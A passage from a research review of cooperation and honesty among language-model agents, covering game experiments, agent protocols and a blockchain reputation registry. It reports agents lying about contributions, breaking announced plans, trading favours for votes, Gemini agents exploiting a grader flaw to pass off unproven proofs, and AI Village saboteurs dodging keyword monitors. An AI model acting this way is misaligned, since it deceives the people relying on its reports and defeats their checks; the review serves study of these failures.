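| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Some messages praised donors that had given nothing or criticised donors that had given, but the agents kept cooperating despite these errors. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave and never gossiped, the reasoning models criticised it in 92% of encounters, and other agents gave to it much less often.

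In a further test, donors could also publish an account of what they had done. DeepSeek in reasoning mode always gave and always told the truth, and o4-mini reported truthfully 97% of the time. Qwen and Llama sometimes gave nothing but claimed to have given, which reduced their earnings in the end. These lies are easier to expose than misreported intentions because the recipient knows what the donor did and can contradict the false account.

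Gossip helped reasoning models keep giving only when the game had no known end. When they knew how many rounds remained, they mostly stopped, even with gossip.

### Why reputation worked in some studies and not in others

The three studies differ in what agents could see, say and refuse:

| | CoopEval's reputation games | RepuNet | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees an agent's conduct | Its partner, and later partners through a record | Its partner, and others through private gossip | Its partner, and everyone through public gossip |
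| Can reports be false? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can an agent refuse a partner? | No | Yes | No, but a donor can refuse to give |
| Agents' goals | Own points | Half selfish, half altruistic | Own long-term payoff |
| Cooperation | 23 to 32 on the scale above | 85% to 98% | 60% to 100% |

False reports can't explain the disagreement, because reputation did worst in the only study where the record was guaranteed to be true. The payoffs don't explain it either, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. In Heller and Mohlin's terms, g is 1 in both studies, while l is 1 in CoopEval and 0.5 in RepuNet. In their model, RepuNet's payoffs make it harder to sustain cooperation based on partners' records, but RepuNet's agents cooperated more.

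The freedom to drop a partner probably accounts for much of RepuNet's success. Its agents can avoid a known defector, while an agent in CoopEval has to play and can protect itself only by defecting, which goes on its own record.

ALIGN's agents had no such freedom, so something else must explain their cooperation. One likely reason is that they learned from gossip how to interpret each other's conduct. CoopEval's records listed actions under neutral codes such as "A0" and "A1", and each agent had to work out for itself what they implied about a partner. In ALIGN, witnesses stated in their messages whether they approved. Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply for most models when they did not know what the digits meant. It was higher when they knew that 1 was good and 0 was bad, but several models still cooperated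 less than with gossip.

ALIGN's agents also had more help than CoopEval's. They reflected on their strategy after each round, and their prompts explained how to find an equilibrium. Without the explanation, DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated fully, but Llama and Kimi cooperated less. CoopEval also mixed strong models with weak ones, and a few erratic agents can make everyone more suspicious. Adding messages to CoopEval's records while keeping everything else the same would show how much the wording matters.

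### Adding institutions one at a time

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) let agents talk about their plans, which CoopEval did not, and counted how often they did something other than what they had announced. Five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each has 20 tokens a round and gets back 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes.

The researchers started with silent groups in which every agent ran the same model, then added public and private messages, mixed groups, managers, salaries, anonymous punishment and elections. They counted an announcement as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than five tokens or a quarter of the announced amount. They also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude scored 100% in silent groups while contributing half its tokens.

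Average cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public messages, whether or not agents could also write privately. Grok 3's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen Plus reached only 62% with both kinds of message, and it acted against 20% of its announcements, compared with 34% when it had only public messages. Private messages alone helped much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with them (31.5%) than without any messages (55.5%).

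Tewolde and colleagues leave cheap talk out of their mechanisms because defecting is still the best choice in a single game, even when agents can talk. But in this experiment the same five agents met for 20 rounds, so each could react to what the others did after speaking. The figures are also rather unstable. Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time in one set of silent games with no manager and 96% of the time in another.

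When the researchers put five of the six models in a group and let them elect a manager, 99% to 100% of contributions were above zero. Qwen contributed almost 19 tokens on average, though it had contributed nothing in silent groups made up only of Qwen agents. Without a manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one mix without Qwen.

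Containing a defector seems to depend on which other agents are in the group as well as how many defectors there are. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two, and four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating in 99.5% of cases. But a single Qwen agent was enough to lower cooperation in one mix that did not include Grok, the other defector.

**Enforcement.** A manager can see each agent's contribution and can spend tokens to punish or reward agents, with each token changing the target's payoff by three. Managers reportedly raised Grok's cooperation from 16% to 100%, and Qwen's from 0% to between 56% and 76%. Qwen still did not follow through on 13% to 33% of its announcements.

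The researchers conclude that enforcement by managers gets defectors to cooperate without making them honest. But the groups with managers could also talk, and the comparison groups could not. Talking without a manager had already raised cooperation to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen, so managers added little for Grok and may have added nothing for Qwen. The claim about honesty is better supported, because Qwen failed to do what it had announced both with and without a manager. The managers punished low contributions but not lying, so agents had little reason to become honest.

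**Wages.** A salary of five tokens a round made the manager's job worth having, and private deals to get or keep it became more common. Claude's rate rose from 20 to about 24 deals per 100 agent-rounds, and Qwen's from 12 to about 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok started making deals too, but GPT-4o never did. A deal for votes, though not a broken promise, gives a manager a reason to punish some agents and spare others regardless of what they contributed.

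**Reduced oversight.** Most models broke more announcements when punishment became anonymous, though the increase could be small. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from zero to 2.4%. DeepSeek remained honest.

**Elections.** The agents voted every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private offers. Groups running a single model re-elected the sitting manager in all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 8.3% of elections, and the job passed back and forth between two models. Voters in single-model groups had little reason to expect a better manager because all the candidates were copies of the same model, so their result may not mean that elections failed.

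Elections also seem a poor way to find good managers if voters judge candidates by how much the candidates contributed. Grok contributed little as an ordinary member, but groups it managed earned nearly as much as those managed by Claude, the best manager. GPT-4o contributed reliably but was not among the best elected managers.

### Punishment that agents choose

The groups in that study could not choose whether to have a manager who could punish them. People who can choose often move to groups with sanctions, as Gürerk and colleagues found in 2006. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents a similar choice in a public goods game and found that reasoning models tended to free-ride.

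Later results suggest that reasoning models follow incentives more closely than chat models do, rather than simply being more selfish. In CoopEval's single games, recent models defected with or without reasoning. In ALIGN, reasoning models gave when gossip made giving worthwhile and mostly stopped when they knew the game would end. For such models, a sanction has to be large and likely enough to make cooperation the better choice.

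Agents can also punish broken agreements without an institution. Kramár and colleagues (2022) studied agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Agents that broke agreements benefited until others punished them. Moves in Diplomacy become public, so the victims could see who had broken an agreement. The client in the lease example, however, may not notice thirty bad pages until long after it has paid.

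### Agents that think alike

Two agents running on the same model may have a further reason to cooperate, because each can expect the other to make the same decision. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models playing a prisoner's dilemma a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Their full cooperation started between 60% and 80%.

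Many of the models treated the score as the probability p that the other agent would make the same choice. With CoopEval's payoffs, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p. If an agent assumes that the other agent defects whenever the two don't match, defecting has an expected payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates when p is above 1/2. If it assumes that the other agent does the opposite whenever they don't match, defecting has an expected payoff of p + 3(1 − p), so it cooperates only when p is above 3/4.

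Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because an agent's choice is evidence about what a similar agent will choose, while causal decision theorists reject it because the choice does not cause the other agent to do anything. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way and defected even when the score was 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed neither pattern. Its cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero as the score rose further.

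Similarity is less useful in larger groups. If each of four other agents has an independent 90% chance of making the same choice, the chance that all four do is about 66%. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation became much harder when there were more than two players.

The models were also easy to mislead. The choice of tests behind the similarity score made little difference, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Cooperation was more consistent when the models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning, but they systematically rated themselves as highly similar. A deceiver could exploit this by imitating another agent's reasoning and then defecting.

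### What each mechanism requires

The experiments usually supplied the conditions that make a mechanism work. Outside a simulation, somebody has to provide them:

| Mechanism | Verifiable action | Lasting identity | Honest reporters | Trusted third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The partner must see it | Yes, so that the two recognise each other | No | No |
| Reputation | A witness must see it | Yes, known to all possible partners | Enough to outweigh false reports, unless the record is automatic | Only if someone keeps a central record |
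| Mediator | No, because the mediator acts itself | No | No | Yes, to follow its published rule |
| Contract | Whoever carries out the payments must be able to check it | Only until the payments are complete | Only if payment depends on reports | Yes, or a program that both sides trust |
| Manager with sanctions | The manager must see it | Yes, while the agent belongs to the group | No, if the manager sees it directly | Yes, to punish fairly |
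| Similarity score | No | No | No | Yes, to measure similarity accurately |

Contracts scored highest in CoopEval, where the program always detected who had cooperated. In many real jobs, cheating might go unnoticed. The penalty of just over 2 that secures sharing in the trust game is enough only if cheating is always detected. If it is detected only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 8. That is more than the partner can earn from the deal, so the partner would have to put down a deposit for the contract to collect the penalty.

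A mediator avoids this problem only if it can carry out the action itself. It can book a table or release a payment, but it can't make a translator translate page thirty carefully. For the lease, it could hold the client's money until the work arrives, but somebody would still have to read all forty pages before the money was released.

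## How deployed agents find each other, and what has been observed

The hiring agent in the lease example started with four offers. In practice it would first have to find translators, and it would rely mostly on what their owners had written about them.

### Descriptions that owners write themselves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. An agent asks a server for its tools and receives a name, a description and a request format for each, all supplied by whoever runs the server. The language model can then pick a tool by comparing the descriptions with what its user wants.

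The list can include annotations, such as a note that a tool only reads data. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls all annotations hints because nothing guarantees that they match what the tool does. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires an agent's software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its safety rules, so developers have to build in the checks themselves.

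Once a tool has answered, the software can also check that the answer fits the output format, if the server has declared one. A weather tool might have to return a number for the temperature, but any number would pass.

The specification also recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time, which makes the lists easier to store. A fixed order would favour whichever tool came first if buyers behaved like those in the Gemini markets in *Toolflation*.

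The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google created and the Linux Foundation now governs, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes it. Other agents read the card to decide whether the agent suits a task, according to A2A Protocol's *Agent discovery*. They can find cards at a standard address on the owner's website, in a curated catalogue, or through a link someone has given them.

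According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card needs a name, a description and a list of skills, among other things, but the provider's details and a digital signature are optional. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that agents should check the website's security certificate and verify at least one signature before they trust a card. A valid signature shows that the card comes from whoever holds the signing key and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show this if the owner signs with a test key copied from a published standard, because anybody can use that key. Lumar's *A2A agent card* includes this mistake in its list of faults.

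| Information | What an agent can verify |
|---|---|
| The website that hosts an agent (A2A) | That it has reached the right website, from the certificate |
| A signed agent card (A2A) | That it comes from the key's holder and nobody has altered it |
| An agent's description and skills (A2A) | Nothing, unless it tests the agent itself |
| A tool's description and annotations (MCP) | Nothing, unless it tests the tool itself |
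| A tool's output format (MCP) | That each answer fits the format, once it arrives |
| Conduct in earlier deals | Nothing, because neither protocol supplies a shared record |

A2A does track a job with statuses such as "completed", "failed" and "rejected", but the agent doing the work reports them. A translator could hand over ten good pages and thirty bad ones and mark the job as completed.

An agent is more likely to state its intentions in messages about a particular job than on its card, and neither protocol checks whether those messages are true. Many owners don't even get the card right. While building a public listing of agent cards, Lane (2026) concluded that most published cards are not actually A2A cards.

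### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard intended to add the missing record of conduct. It defines three registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company has to run. The identity registry gives each agent a number, the reputation registry collects feedback from clients, and the validation registry is meant to store independent checks of agents' work.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and reputation records on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found no working validation registry on any of the three chains.

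| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

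Of about 173,000 registered agents, only about 12,000 declare a service that a client could try to use. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little real operation.

The descriptions do little to help clients compare agents. Among agents with a usable description, 77% share one of 50 texts. Their owners probably registered large numbers of agents from templates, rather than copying successful rivals the way the Gemini sellers did.

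An agent's registered owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but they can get around this by opening another account. Anyone else can rate it without showing that they ever dealt with it. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents there typically use, so most of the others had probably never paid an agent.

The registry can return an agent's average rating, which is easy to manipulate. If an agent has four ratings that average 80 out of 100, its owner can raise the average to 90 by adding four ratings of 100. These cost roughly one cent in total at the typical fee on Base, which is about a quarter of a cent per rating. A single rating of 130 would also work, because the registry doesn't limit ratings to between 0 and 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to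 zero.

The registry's designers anticipated part of this problem. They warn clients not to average everyone's feedback, and they expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues report that this system for rating reviewers does not exist yet.

The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than the others. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source, but unrelated people can also use the same service to fund their accounts. The behaviour of the largest groups is better evidence of coordination, since they moved from agent to agent and left the same scores and labels.

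Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, flagged feedback raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain.

This registry avoids the problem in Pei's model, where agents erase their bad reviews. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but the entry stays visible, and the agent can't delete it. An agent can still outnumber bad ratings with false good ones. An owner can also sell an agent's identity. Feedback is attached to the agent's number rather than to its owner, so a deceiver could presumably buy a good record.

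None of this shows that false ratings win clients. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on a score. On Base, the typical agent whose payments they could trace had received only $0.70, so there was little to gain from deceiving its clients. Some of the coordinated feedback may come from people testing the system.

### Agents that traded for real people

The payments on Base record real trade, but they don't show how the payer chose the agent or what the agent had promised. Most of the work also happens outside the blockchain, where the researchers can't observe it.

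Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, is better documented. The program selected agents at random, and each could list an item, make an offer on another agent's item, or close a deal. More than 500 items were on offer, and the agents had to find suitable trades themselves. They seem to have chosen by item and price, as Anthropic mentions no ratings or records of past conduct. Sellers sometimes had a choice of buyers. For example, several agents wanted the same lab-grown ruby and bid it up from $60 to $65.

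Anthropic did not measure whether agents misstated their intentions, but the published messages include some misleading bargaining. One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, then told a seller "I ain't got much" and got the price down from $75 to $65. The agent misrepresented its budget rather than its intentions, and the seller's agent could have checked the claim against the advertisement.

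The agents also had little opportunity to break a promise, because they agreed the deals but the employees exchanged the goods in person. Colleagues have good reason to honour a deal, whatever their agents are like. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents trading for companies might face very different incentives.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

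Agents in a Google DeepMind case study had more opportunity to cheat. Constantin (2026) describes the study in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. Six of the company's researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a bulletin board, message each other and study a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted.

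The instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected. In the first hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems without cheating. One agent then discovered a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproven conjectures as proved. The trick spread through the library, and 27 minutes later there were no problems left. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited others' work, boycotted or filed complaints.

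The library helped the trick spread because the system presented every accepted proof, including the false ones, as work to learn from. Agents in evolutionary models similarly copy whatever earns the most. Newcomers to a marketplace could also learn to deceive if they were shown its most successful offers and some of those had succeeded through false claims.

More agents objected than cheated, but this didn't protect the remaining problems from cheating. Only the grader enforced the ban, and the cheating agents had already fooled it. The objectors could complain or refuse to go along, but they apparently had no way to penalise anyone.

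The number of agents that objected is still notable. In the 2023 simulations of direct punishment, agents learned to punish defectors only when they gained by it, but Constantin mentions no reward for the Gemini agents that filed complaints. If other models behave similarly, a marketplace might get useful reports of cheating without rewarding agents for them, although somebody would still have to act on the reports.

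The cheating agents made false claims about work they had done, not about what they intended to do. Constantin also describes only one run. Without a comparison group that could penalise cheats, or one that had no shared library, it is impossible to tell how much penalties would have mattered or how much the library did. The researchers had set out to study collaboration, and the cheating made the run newsworthy. Similar runs without cheating would attract less attention, so this one doesn't show how often agents cheat.

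### Judging honesty in the AI Village

In the AI Village, a public project, agents running models from several companies work together and talk in a group chat. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an exercise in which 12 of these agents had to build a computer game together. Every morning each agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. An ordinary die would produce two saboteurs a day on average. A saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote out anyone they suspected.

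Two agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on their second attempts. Four others got caught, including one running Claude Haiku 4.5 that had announced its plan in the group chat.

The agents that weren't saboteurs wrote programs to search new code for words related to eggs, and added more words whenever they caught a saboteur. These searches, based on earlier offences, caught the clumsy saboteurs but missed Opus 4.6, which drew an egg as a shape instead of writing about one.

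The agents also wrongly convicted GPT-5 of sabotage. GPT-5 had said little on the first day because of technical problems, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "egg" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. Every other agent went along with this, and GPT-5 apologised. When agents share their suspicions, a unanimous complaint may therefore be based on one agent's mistake.

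This was an informal game rather than an experiment. Some agents never rolled a 1, so the results can't be used to rank the models by their skill at deception. Saboteurs were required to deceive and everyone else was told to expect it, which probably made the agents more suspicious than in ordinary work. Tekofsky picked out the most entertaining moments, so false accusations may be less common than the account suggests.

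The agents' intentions are not always clear, even here, where the die determined who was supposed to deceive. Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to sabotage and called its refusal ethical, but Tekofsky thinks it was worried about being voted out. She writes both that GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage and that it planned to but got cold feet, and these accounts differ on whether it decided against the sabotage.
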